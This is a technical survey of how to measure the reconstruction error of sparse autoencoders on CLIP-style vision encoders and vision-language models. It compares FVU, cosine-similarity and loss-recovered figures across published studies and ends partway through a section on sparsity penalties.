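# Reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders on vision and vision-language models

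## What does a sparse autoencoder leave unexplained, and how is it measured?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes a vector from inside the larger network and approximates it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The sum rarely equals the original vector, and the difference between them is called the reconstruction error. The larger this error is, the less of the network an analyst can claim to have described by studying the directions. Much of the early work was on language models, but researchers have since applied the method to networks that process images, including CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, and vision-language models, which write answers to questions about pictures.

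### Activations and dictionaries

These networks are transformers, which split their input into tokens (word fragments in a text, small squares in an image) and keep one vector for each. Every layer computes an update to each vector and adds it. The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the activation that an SAE is usually trained to reconstruct. SAEs can also be trained on the separate outputs of a layer's components, such as its MLP block, so a reported error should specify both the layer and the site within it.

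A single coordinate of an activation, or neuron, is hard to interpret because it often responds to unrelated things, such as cellphones and rulers (*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, 2025). One proposed explanation is the superposition hypothesis, the starting point of *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024). Under this hypothesis, a network with $n$ dimensions represents far more than $n$ concepts, each as a direction. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere, but the interference stays small because only a few concepts are present in any one input.

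If that is right, an analyst needs a list of directions much longer than the number of dimensions, plus a rule for picking the few that are in use. The list is called the dictionary, and each entry is a feature. The same paper points out that the hypothesis need not be true for this exercise to be worthwhile, because a faithful and sparse description would be useful even if some of the network's computation did not fit it. But the hypothesis explains why people expected a sparse sum to work and why a large leftover matters.

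### The equations

Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ numbers and let the dictionary hold $M$ features. The standard SAE has an encoder, which computes the strength of every feature, and a decoder, which adds the features up:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

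ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or on with a positive strength $f_i(x)$. The columns $d_i$ of the decoder matrix are the feature directions. The two bias vectors $b$ are constants that the SAE learns along with the matrices.

An L1 SAE learns all of this by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the total strength of the active features times a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. Penalising the number of active features would be better, but a count has no useful gradient, so total strength is used instead. The decoder columns need a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns, with no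 change in the output.

The L1 penalty pushes feature strengths below their correct values, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a feature's correct strength is 1 and $\lambda = 1$. Training minimises $(1-f)^2 + f$, where $f$ is the strength the SAE assigns. The minimum is at $f = 1/2$, so the SAE rebuilds only half the vector even though it has the right feature. Part of an L1 SAE's error therefore comes from the training rule rather than from the activations.

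A TopK SAE avoids the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use the encoder

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big),$$

which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Here $b_{\text{pre}}$ plays the part of $b_{\text{dec}}$ above, and the core training loss is the squared error alone. Every token gets exactly $k$ features, whether it is a patch of blank sky or a crowded street. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax this: their version fixes the number of active features only on average over a batch, so that some tokens get more and others fewer. JumpReLU SAEs, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced, give each feature its own learned threshold and switch it off below that value.

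Whatever the variant, one identity holds for every activation:

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon(x).$$

The term $\varepsilon(x)$ is everything the SAE leaves out, and it is easy to overlook in studies that edit features. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, first compute the error, then change one feature's strength, decode, and add the error back before passing the activation to the rest of the computation. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of one feature, but it means that a successful edit is no evidence of a good reconstruction, because the edited activation still includes the part the SAE left out.

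### Where image SAEs sit

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that map into the same space. The image encoder is a vision transformer. It splits the picture into non-overlapping squares and turns each into a vector called a patch token. An additional learned vector, the CLS token, goes through the layers alongside the patch tokens and gathers information about the whole picture. A linear projection then maps the CLS token's final value into the shared space to produce the encoder's output. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the ViT-B/32 version has 49 patch tokens and one CLS token, each with 768 numbers.

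To classify a picture $I$, CLIP needs no task-specific training. Someone writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a tabby cat", and the text encoder turns it into a vector. The score for a class with text $t$ is the cosine similarity

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t) = \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert_2\, \lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert_2},$$

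and the class with the highest score wins. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities, which makes it possible to compute a cross-entropy loss: minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class.

SAEs can be trained at two different places in this architecture. One is the residual stream inside the encoder, using patch tokens, CLS tokens or both. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025) does this at each layer of ViT-B/32, with dictionaries of 49,152 features, 64 times the width of the activation. The other is the pooled embedding, the single vector that the encoder outputs for the whole image. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis et al., 2026) trains a TopK SAE there. Reconstruction error on the pooled embedding doesn't measure how well the same method would reconstruct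 the 49 patch vectors that fed into it.

The third target lies outside CLIP, in the ordinary language model that a LLaVA-style model joins to a vision encoder. The picture passes through some or all of the CLIP layers, a projection maps the resulting patch vectors into the language model's word-vector space, and the language model receives the projected vectors together with the tokens of the user's question. The positions that the picture occupies in the language model's residual stream are called image tokens. A patch token and an image token may correspond to the same square of the picture, but they belong to different networks, usually with different widths, so an SAE trained on one cannot simply be used on the other.

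### Measuring the error

Sparsity comes first, because the other measures depend on it. L0 is the average number of active features per token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert f(x) \rVert_0 .$$

L0, the number of features active on an input, equals $k$ for a TopK SAE but has to be measured for an L1 SAE, where it results from training. For images, L0 also depends on whether it is counted per token or per image. Joseph and colleagues tabulate both, and with 50 tokens per image, the per-image value is about 50 times the per-token value.

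The raw squared error is hard to interpret, because it grows with the scale of the activations. Double every activation and its reconstruction, and the squared error quadruples although nothing about the fit has changed. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as the reason for reporting explained variance instead. The usual remedy is to divide by the error of a trivial guess, the mean activation $\bar{x}$. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, here in the form that Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use:

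$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}.$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always outputting the mean. Some papers report $R^2$, which is another name for explained variance. Because the formula weights each direction by its variance, a few very large activations can distort the result.

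Another common score is the average cosine similarity between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, the same formula as CLIP's but now with an activation and its reconstruction in the two slots:

$$\cos(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{\langle x, \hat{x}\rangle}{\lVert x\rVert_2\, \lVert \hat{x}\rVert_2}.$$

Cosine similarity ignores length, so an SAE that returned every activation at half its correct length would still score 1. FVU counts this shrinkage as error. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) reports both metrics, along with the raw squared error, which is good practice.

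This invented example uses three activations with two numbers each and a mean of $(2,2)$. The SAE has a dictionary of two features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and no biases. It keeps only the strongest feature ($k = 1$), or the first if the two tie.

| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from mean | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | (4, 0) | 1 | 5 | 0.97 |
| (1, 4) | (0, 4) | 1 | 5 | 0.97 |
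| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Total or average | | 3 | 12 | 0.88 |

The FVU is $3/12 = 0.25$ and the explained variance is 0.75. If the SAE had output $(0,0)$ every time, the squared errors would have been 17, 17 and 2, and the FVU would have been $36/12 = 3$. FVU can therefore exceed 1, which is the value the SAE would get by always outputting the mean.

Published papers also use the name FVU for different formulas. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) defines it as $\mathrm{Var}(x-\hat{x})/\mathrm{Var}(x)$. Read literally, the numerator is the variance of the errors around their own mean, so a constant offset in the reconstruction does not raise the FVU. The errors in the table, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, do not average to zero, and the literal formula gives about 0.11 where the other formula gave 0.25. A well-trained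 decoder bias should remove most of such an offset, so the gap is probably small in practice.

Preprocessing is likely to matter more. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1 before computing the error, and Stevens and colleagues also normalise before training; the aircraft study subtracts the mean but does not rescale. Rescaling makes each token count about equally, whereas long vectors would otherwise dominate both the numerator and the denominator. The choice of tokens also has an effect. If an evaluation pools two kinds of token whose means lie far apart, such as patch and CLS tokens, the distance between the means enters the denominator, so the same squared error yields a lower FVU, on average, than it would on either kind alone.

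### Measuring the damage

FVU weights all variance equally, although the network may barely use a direction with large variance and depend heavily on one with little. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models, notes that FVU does not account for the error's effect on downstream loss.

To measure that effect, researchers splice. They run the network up to the chosen layer, replace the activation $x$ with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, let the remaining layers run as usual, and record the loss. Unlike in the editing procedure of Stevens and colleagues, nobody adds the error back. Call the result $H_{\text{splice}}$ and the loss of the untouched network $H_{\text{orig}}$. The plainest summary is the increase,

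$$\text{splice cost} = H_{\text{splice}} - H_{\text{orig}}.$$

An increase of 0.2 might be small or large depending on how much the layer matters, so many papers compare it with a worst case. Zero ablation replaces the activation with a vector of zeros and gives a third loss, $H_{\text{zero}}$. Loss recovered is the share of the gap that the reconstruction closes:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{splice}}}{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{orig}}} = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{splice}} - H_{\text{orig}}}{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{orig}}}.$$

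The two forms give the same number. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for language-model SAEs, uses the first form (with both signs reversed), and the Gated SAE paper uses the second.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a network has a loss of 3.0 when intact, 11.0 with the layer zeroed and 3.2 with the reconstruction in place. The splice cost is 0.2, and the loss recovered is

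$$\frac{11.0 - 3.2}{11.0 - 3.0} = \frac{7.8}{8.0} = 97.5\%.$$

If the zero-ablation loss were 5.0 and everything else stayed the same, the score would fall to $1.8/2.0 = 90\%$, even though the SAE would be no worse and would do the same harm to the network. The percentage depends as much on how destructive zero-ablation is as on the quality of the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues object to the score because zeroing the residual stream of a language model does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They prefer to measure how much training compute a language model would need to reach the spliced loss from scratch. That measure requires a known relation between compute and loss, which may not be available for a given vision encoder.

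For a language model, the loss in these formulas is the cross-entropy of next-token prediction. For CLIP, it is the classification loss described above, for which loss recovered has other flaws. A LLaVA-style model outputs text, so the loss is measured on the predicted text even when the reconstruction replaces only image-token activations. Percentages with the same label can therefore measure performance on different tasks, so it is safer to quote the underlying losses where a paper gives them.

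### Why an error needs its L0

The invented SAE above had an FVU of 0.25 with one active feature per activation. With two, it reconstructs every activation exactly, and the FVU drops to 0. For example, $(4,1)$ is four times the first feature plus once the second. The activations and the dictionary are unchanged, so the FVU fell only because the SAE used more features per activation. Exact reconstruction is easy when an SAE can use as many features as there are dimensions.

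With signed coefficients, any $n$ independent directions can rebuild any $n$-dimensional vector exactly, whether or not the directions mean anything. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the width of the model. A low error is informative only if $k$ is much smaller than that width. *Jumping Ahead* describes a trade-off between sparsity and faithfulness, in which improving one typically worsens the other for a given training method and dictionary size.

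An SAE that explains 90% of the variance in an image encoder and another that explains 80% in a language model don't, on those figures alone, show whether image or text activations are easier to decompose. If the image SAE used 500 features per token and the text SAE used 50, the text activations might well be easier. Such mismatches occur even within a single paper. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) trains SAEs on the CLS token of two CLIP encoders, with $k = 64$ for ViT-B/32 and $k = 256$ for ViT-B/16, so any difference between their FVUs combines the effects of the encoder and the fourfold difference in $k$.

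There are two fair ways to compare the reconstruction error of SAEs. One is to compare them at the same L0. This is easy for TopK SAEs, where L0 is a setting, and harder for L1 SAEs, where one must tune $\lambda$ until L0 matches or interpolate between runs on either side. The other is to train a series of SAEs with different values of $k$ or $\lambda$ and compare their curves of error against L0. The ranking is the same at every L0 tested unless the curves cross, which a comparison at a single L0 would not show. Karvonen and colleagues advise training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200 alongside directly comparable baselines.

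Comparing reconstruction errors fairly also requires dictionaries of the same size. A larger dictionary makes the choice of each active feature more informative, so a lower error at the same L0 may come only from the extra entries. In the limiting case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide dictionary could hold a separate entry for every possible activation and reconstruct perfectly with $k = 1$, while revealing no structure.

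Even at equal L0, comparisons are imperfect when the networks have different widths. Sixty-four active features are a twelfth of the 768 dimensions in ViT-B/32, but only a sixty-fourth of the 4,096 dimensions common in language models with seven billion parameters. The narrower network is therefore closer to the point where reconstruction is trivial. The definitions above include no agreed correction for this, so comparisons with large language models tend to favor small vision encoders.

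## How much of a vision encoder's activity do sparse autoencoders reconstruct?

With 20 to 64 active features per token, published SAEs leave from 3% to a little over a third of the variance in a vision encoder's activations unexplained. For CLIP, the encoder with the most results, the figure is usually between 10% and 30%. CLIP-Scope, an early set of SAEs from 2024, explained 64% to 76% of the variance at most layers of CLIP ViT-L/14, leaving 24% to 36% unexplained.

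More recent papers cover more encoders. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) made the widest comparison in *Beyond Semantics*, training one SAE on each of twelve encoders. The table below compares their results with those of three other studies. All scores are FVUs, calculated as one minus the explained variance where a paper reports that instead. ImageNet-1K is a standard collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

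| Source | Encoder | Layer | Tokens | SAE type | Dictionary size | L0 | Training images | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1 to 11 | All patches | TopK | 49,152 | 64 | ImageNet-1K | 0.17 to 0.32 |
| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0, MLP output | All patches | L1 | 49,152 | 57 | ImageNet-1K | 0.11 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 11, 17, 22, 23, output | CLS | BatchTopK | 16,384 (12,288 at the output) | 20 | ImageNet | 0.25, 0.27, 0.23, 0.24, 0.21 |
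| *Beyond Interpretability* | CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 | Final | CLS | TopK | 3,072 | 64 and 256 | One smaller dataset per SAE | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| Ro and colleagues | Twelve encoders | Late layers | Patch | BatchTopK | 32 times the width | 29 to 32 | ImageNet-1K | 0.03 to 0.22 |

At test time, a BatchTopK SAE's result for one image should not depend on the other images in the batch. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* therefore gives each feature a fixed threshold, which is its smallest positive activation in each batch, averaged over several batches. With these thresholds, the L0 differs slightly from its target, usually by less than 10%.

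### Encoder family and size

Ro and colleagues trained SAEs the same way for all twelve encoders. They sampled four patch tokens at random from each ImageNet-1K training image, set the target L0 to 30 and made each dictionary 32 times as wide as the activation. They evaluated the SAEs on the ImageNet-1K validation images. The encoders belong to four families. CLIP and SigLIP2 were trained on images paired with text, DINOv2 on images alone, and DeiT3 on images with class labels. The letters S, B, L and G stand for small, base, large and giant.

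| Encoder | Layer | L0 | FVU | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | Last | 30.2 | 0.099 | 0.923 |
| CLIP-L/14 | Last | 29.3 | 0.176 | 0.873 |
| CLIP-L/14, 336 pixels | Last | 29.7 | 0.115 | 0.913 |
| DINOv2-B | 11th (second to last) | 29.4 | 0.039 | 0.911 |
| DINOv2-L | 23rd (second to last) | 30.4 | 0.115 | 0.917 |
| DINOv2-G | 40th (last) | 30.7 | 0.062 | 0.912 |
| DeiT3-S | 10th | 32.1 | 0.123 | 0.941 |
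| DeiT3-B | 9th | 32.3 | 0.215 | 0.900 |
| DeiT3-L | 18th | 31.5 | 0.170 | 0.930 |
| SigLIP2-B | 12th (last) | 30.0 | 0.030 | 0.948 |
| SigLIP2-L | 24th (last) | 29.6 | 0.042 | 0.925 |
| SigLIP2-G | 27th (last) | 30.1 | 0.116 | 0.918 |

SigLIP2 and DINOv2 have the lowest FVU, and DeiT3 has the highest. These differences could come from the model family, the layer, or both, because the DeiT3 SAEs sit two or more layers before the end of the network, while those for CLIP and SigLIP2 sit at the end.

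Cosine similarity also gives a different order. DINOv2-B has the second-lowest FVU of the twelve but the third-lowest cosine similarity, and DeiT3-S, which is ninth by FVU, comes second by cosine. The rank correlation between the two orderings is only about 0.3. A short calculation gives a sense of the discrepancy. If the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ has cosine similarity $c$ with the activation $x$, then even after rescaling $\hat{x}$ to the best possible length, the squared error is

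$$\min_a \lVert x - a\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 = (1 - c^2)\,\lVert x\rVert_2^2 .$$

The average cosine similarity between a token and its reconstruction is 0.911 for DINOv2-B, which leaves about 17% of the token's squared length outside the reconstruction's direction, although the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is only 3.9%. For DeiT3-B, the average is 0.900, which leaves about 19%, and the FVU is 21.5%. These percentages are rough because they are calculated from averages, and tokens vary. Still, the SAEs recover the direction of a typical token about equally well in the two encoders. Most of the fivefold gap in FVU probably comes from a few very long token vectors, which can dominate the metric, and from how far each encoder's mean activation lies from zero. The ranking of encoder families by FVU is therefore weak evidence about how easily their ordinary patch tokens decompose.

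The effect of model size is also hard to interpret. The smallest encoder has the lowest FVU in all four families, but in DINOv2 and DeiT3 the middle size has the highest. The fixed target of 30 features also favours narrow encoders, because it allows one feature for every 13 of DeiT3-S's 384 dimensions but only one for every 51 of DINOv2-G's 1,536.

The two ViT-L/14 versions of CLIP are easier to compare, because they have the same width, dictionary size and layer. The FVU is 0.176 for the standard version and 0.115 for the one that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. The 336-pixel version divides each image into 576 patches instead of 256, so each patch covers a smaller part of the picture and may be simpler to describe. The difference could also come from the unusually long vectors that Ro and colleagues observed for many background patches in the 336-pixel version, since reconstructing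 long vectors well lowers the FVU. Their measurements don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Layer depth

Joseph and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of CLIP ViT-B/32, varying only the layer. Explained variance for layers 1 to 11 was 0.83, 0.68, 0.70, 0.80, 0.69, 0.78, 0.79, 0.81, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.78. Apart from layer 1, it tends to be lower in the early layers than in the late ones, and it drops slightly after layer 9.

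The jump in explained variance at layer 4 is suspicious. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream share much of their content, so a ten-point rise at one layer that reverses at the next is unexpected. The variance formula doesn't explain the jump, because cosine similarity follows the same pattern (0.790, 0.858 and 0.791 for layers 3 to 5). A plausible cause is variation between training runs, since Joseph and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 and some layers may have ended up with a better setting than others. If so, differences of up to about ten points between single layers could be noise, and only the broad pattern is worth interpreting.

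Whether reconstruction of CLIP ViT-L/14's CLS token gets better or worse with depth depends on the dictionary size. With 1,024 features, the same as the activation's width, and a target of 20 active ones, the explained variance falls from 74.7% at layer 11 to 70.4% at layer 17, 68.7% at layer 22 and 67.2% at layer 23. With 65,536 features, the values at the same layers are 73.5%, 72.5%, 77.4% and 76.8%, so the late layers are reconstructed better than the middle ones.

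Reconstruction also depends on the site within a layer. An L1 SAE on the output of the first MLP block in ViT-B/32 explained 0.892 of the variance with 57 active features per token (L0). At the next two MLP blocks, the L1 SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained explained similar shares (0.907 and 0.903) but used far more active features per token, about 590 and 690.

### Active features and token type

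Of all the settings, the number of active features has the most predictable effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* includes a series of SAEs on the output of CLIP ViT-L/14 that differ only in this number:

| Target L0 | Measured L0 | Explained variance | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 31.3% | 0.687 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 60.6% | 0.394 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 66.8% | 0.332 |
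| 50 | 50.1 | 74.9% | 0.251 |

These are Matryoshka SAEs, a variant that orders the dictionary in nested groups and requires the first groups to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. The paper gives their dictionary size as 16 times the width, but the row for 20 features matches the paper's separate results for a dictionary equal to the width, not those for 16 times the width. The series therefore probably used a dictionary of only 768 features.

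A single active feature explains almost a third of the variance, and each additional feature helps less. Over the whole range, each doubling of the number of active features removes roughly 15% to 20% of the remaining error. Going from 10 features to 50 lowers the FVU only from 0.39 to 0.25, and 50 features are already about one for every 15 dimensions of the output.

This rate allows a rough comparison of CLS and patch tokens. Ro and colleagues and the CLS-token study both used BatchTopK SAEs trained on the 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14, at or next to the final layer. With about 30 active features, the FVU on patch tokens is 0.115. With about 20, the FVU on CLS tokens is 0.24 for a dictionary of 16 times the width and 0.23 for 64 times. At the rate above, increasing the number of active features to 30 would lower the CLS figure to about 0.21, still nearly double the patch figure. The CLS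 token may therefore be harder to reconstruct than the patches at this point in the network. This conclusion is uncertain because long vectors among the patch tokens lower the patch FVU, and the two groups trained their SAEs on different numbers of tokens.

Across papers, a higher L0 often doesn't come with a lower error. At the last layer of ViT-B/32, Joseph and colleagues got an FVU of 0.22 with 64 active features and 49,152 dictionary entries. At the last layer of ViT-B/16, Ro and colleagues got an FVU of 0.099 with about half as many active features and dictionary entries. Both encoders have 768 dimensions, and both groups trained on patch tokens from ImageNet-1K. Part of the difference may come from the encoder, since a ViT-B/32 patch covers four times the area of a ViT-B/16 patch and may contain more to describe. The training rule also differs (TopK versus BatchTopK), and the quality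 of the training may differ too. The two papers don't show how much each factor contributes.

The ViT-B/16 SAEs in *Beyond Interpretability* are a more extreme case. They use 256 active features, a third as many as the activation has dimensions, yet every FVU in the paper's table is at least 0.11. Each SAE has only 3,072 dictionary entries and was trained on a single dataset. The smallest dataset, CUB-200, has about 6,000 training images of 200 bird species. With one CLS vector per image, that is about two training examples per dictionary entry.

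### Dictionary size

The most systematic evidence on dictionary size is again in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, which covers dictionaries from 1 to 64 times the width of the activation at five sites in CLIP ViT-L/14, all with a target L0 of 20. The table gives the explained variance of the BatchTopK SAEs in percent.

| Site | ×1 | ×2 | ×4 | ×8 | ×16 | ×64 |
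|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 73.5 |
| Layer 17 | 70.4 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.5 |
| Layer 22 | 68.7 | 72.6 | 74.9 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 77.4 |
| Layer 23 | 67.2 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
| Output | 70.1 | 74.6 | 77.1 | 78.2 | 78.6 | 79.1 |

Dictionary size affected reconstruction in CLIP mainly at the later layers. In the middle of the network, making the dictionary 64 times as large lowered explained variance by 1.2 points at layer 11 and raised it by 2.1 at layer 17. At the three later sites, it raised explained variance by 8.7 to 9.6 points. More than 70% of that gain came by the time the dictionary was four times the width, and increases beyond eight times added little.

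The last step, from ×16 to ×64, may have brought no real benefit even at the late layers, because the measured L0 rose too. At the output, explained variance rose from 78.6% to 79.1% while L0 rose from 20.2 to 22.2. In the series with different numbers of active features, going from 20 to 50 added 8.1 points of explained variance, or about 0.27 points per feature. At that rate, the two extra active features would account for the whole half-point gain.

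At layer 11, the fall from 74.7% to 73.5% must come from how well the SAE was fitted or from the thresholds it uses at test time. A dictionary of 65,536 entries could contain all 1,024 entries of the smallest one and never use the rest, so its lowest possible error is no higher. The structure of the activations therefore cannot be the only reason the larger dictionaries helped so little.

The Matryoshka SAE results in the same study support this. A Matryoshka SAE has to get several reconstructions right instead of one, which normally reduces its accuracy, by 1.9 to 3.3 points with the smallest dictionaries. But at layer 11 with the ×64 dictionary, the Matryoshka SAE explained 74.5% of the variance with 21.3 active features, while the plain BatchTopK SAE explained 73.5% with 22.9. If both had reached their best, the plain SAE should have explained at least as much variance, since it had only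 one reconstruction to get right and used more features.

One likely contributor is the amount of distinct training data. Every SAE in the study trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 4,096 vectors, or about 410 million vectors in total. Each ImageNet image yields one CLS vector, so training made about 320 passes over the same 1.28 million examples. A larger dictionary has to learn many more directions from those same examples.

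But larger dictionaries did help the late-layer SAEs, which trained on the same images for the same number of steps, so the activations probably differ too. One hint is the study's monosemanticity score, which measures how coherent each feature is. It is the average similarity between images, as judged by a separate encoder (DINOv2), weighted by how strongly the images activate the feature. At layer 11, the average score stays between 0.03 and 0.04 at every dictionary size, barely above the 0.01 of the original neurons. At layer 22, it is 0.14 with the smallest dictionary and rises to 0.21 at ×8 and ×16.

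A reasonable interpretation is that by layer 22 the CLS token contains a lot of information about what kind of object or scene the image shows. Such categories can be divided into narrower ones, which additional dictionary entries can represent. At layer 11, fewer than half of the network's 24 layers have run, and the CLS token may not yet contain many of these distinctions. The study doesn't test this explanation directly, and a similarity score based on DINOv2 could miss features that respond to something other than the type of object or scene.

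The experiment also does not show whether larger dictionaries would keep improving reconstruction with better training. It holds the number of training steps fixed, uses a single target L0 for the dictionary comparison, and reports reconstruction for only one encoder. Establishing a scaling law would require increasing the training along with the dictionary size and repeating the series at several values of L0.

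### Breadth of the training images

An SAE's score depends on which images it trained on and which images it is scored on. The *Beyond Interpretability* SAEs in the first table each trained on one dataset and had FVUs between 0.12 and 0.30. The paper also describes an SAE trained on three datasets together: CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 everyday classes), Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes) and CUB-200 (bird photographs). Its FVU was about 0.21 on CIFAR-100, 0.44 on Tiny-ImageNet and 1.93 on CUB-200. Always outputting the mean would have been better on CUB-200, even though the training data included birds.

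The birds made up only about 4% of the pooled training images, so learning the differences between species would have done little to reduce the SAE's training loss. The FVU formula probably also makes the result look worse, because it divides the error by the variance of the test images' activations, and photographs of birds resemble one another more than photographs of mixed subjects do. If the bird activations had a quarter of the variance of a mixed dataset's, the same absolute error would give an FVU of 0.44 on the mixed dataset and 1.76 on the birds.

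The authors also computed the FVU of each image separately, as a way of deciding when to trust the SAE. They set a threshold that 99% of the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet training images stay under, and counted how many images from other datasets stayed under it too:

| Dataset | Content | Share of images under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | Aircraft models | 0.09% |
| CUB-200 | Bird species | 0.62% |
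| Food101 | Dishes | 0.89% |
| SUN | Scenes | 6.97% |
| Flower102 | Flowers | 22.72% |
| Caltech101 | Objects | 23.82% |
| EuroSAT | Satellite images | 85.52% |

For most of these datasets, the SAE reconstructs a typical image worse than almost any image from the two calibration sets. The satellite images in EuroSAT are an exception, although neither calibration set has much to do with land seen from above. Resolution may be the reason. CIFAR-100 images are 32 pixels wide, and Tiny-ImageNet and EuroSAT images are 64, so all three look blurred when enlarged to CLIP's input size. The other datasets consist of larger photographs. If resolution is the reason, the SAE has partly learned how CLIP represents enlarged, blurry images, and its error on a new dataset depends on image quality as well as subject matter.

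Narrow data can also produce very high scores. The aircraft study mentioned earlier reports an explained variance of 0.9978 (an FVU of about 0.002) on a narrow set of images. Very similar images, a high L0 or a few dominant directions in the activations could each produce such a score, so it doesn't indicate how well an SAE would reconstruct the same encoder's activations on ImageNet.

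## Do image patches need more active features than text tokens?

Two papers from 2025 report that an image patch activates roughly ten times as many features as a text token. In the steering paper, Joseph and colleagues count 300 to 700 active features per patch in CLIP ViT-B/32, against 20 to 50 per token in GPT-2 Small, a language model that also has 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations. In *Prisma*, which presents an open-source toolkit for studying vision models, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report more than 500 per patch, against 12 to 74 per GPT-2 token. They infer that CLIP's representations are much less sparse than those of language models, but do not identify the cause.

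Most of this gap comes from training the CLIP SAEs with a sparsity penalty so weak that many of them use more active features than the activation has dimensions. A smaller gap remains when CLIP and GPT-2 SAEs use similar numbers of active features, but differences in training could explain much of that too.

### The GPT-2 baseline

The GPT-2 figures come from Bloom (2024), *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Bloom trained twelve L1 SAEs, each with about 25,000 features, on 300 million tokens of web text. L0 rises from 12 at the first SAE to 71 at the tenth and averages 42 over all twelve. Explained variance is between 91% and 99%. A reader who re-ran the evaluation on two SAEs got the same L0 but a slightly lower explained variance, because Bloom's formula had not subtracted the mean activation. Bloom then corrected the formula and reported very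 similar values.

All twelve SAEs have the same L1 coefficient, $8 \times 10^{-5}$, but this does not put the same pressure on every layer. Suppose the feature directions are at right angles, and let $a$ be the correct strength of one feature. Shrinkage then reduces its strength to

$$f = \max\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

The feature is active only if $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, so L0 is the number of features above that threshold. If every activation doubles in length, every $a$ doubles too, which has the same effect on L0 as halving $\lambda$. Real feature directions are not all at right angles, but L0 still depends on activation length.

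GPT-2's activations grow in norm with depth, so a fixed sparsity coefficient has less effect in later layers. Bloom credits a colleague with this observation. It could explain part of the rise from 12 to 71 active features, but probably not all of it, because a weaker penalty should also improve reconstruction, and explained variance mostly falls with depth.

Researchers also choose L0 partly by looking at the features. A commenter on Daujotas (2024), *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, who had trained SAEs on language models of width 512, recommends an L0 of 20 to 100 after checking which settings gave features with a consistent meaning. The low L0 figures for language therefore partly reflect what the people who trained the SAEs preferred, and don't measure how many features a word requires.

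### How weak was the penalty on CLIP?

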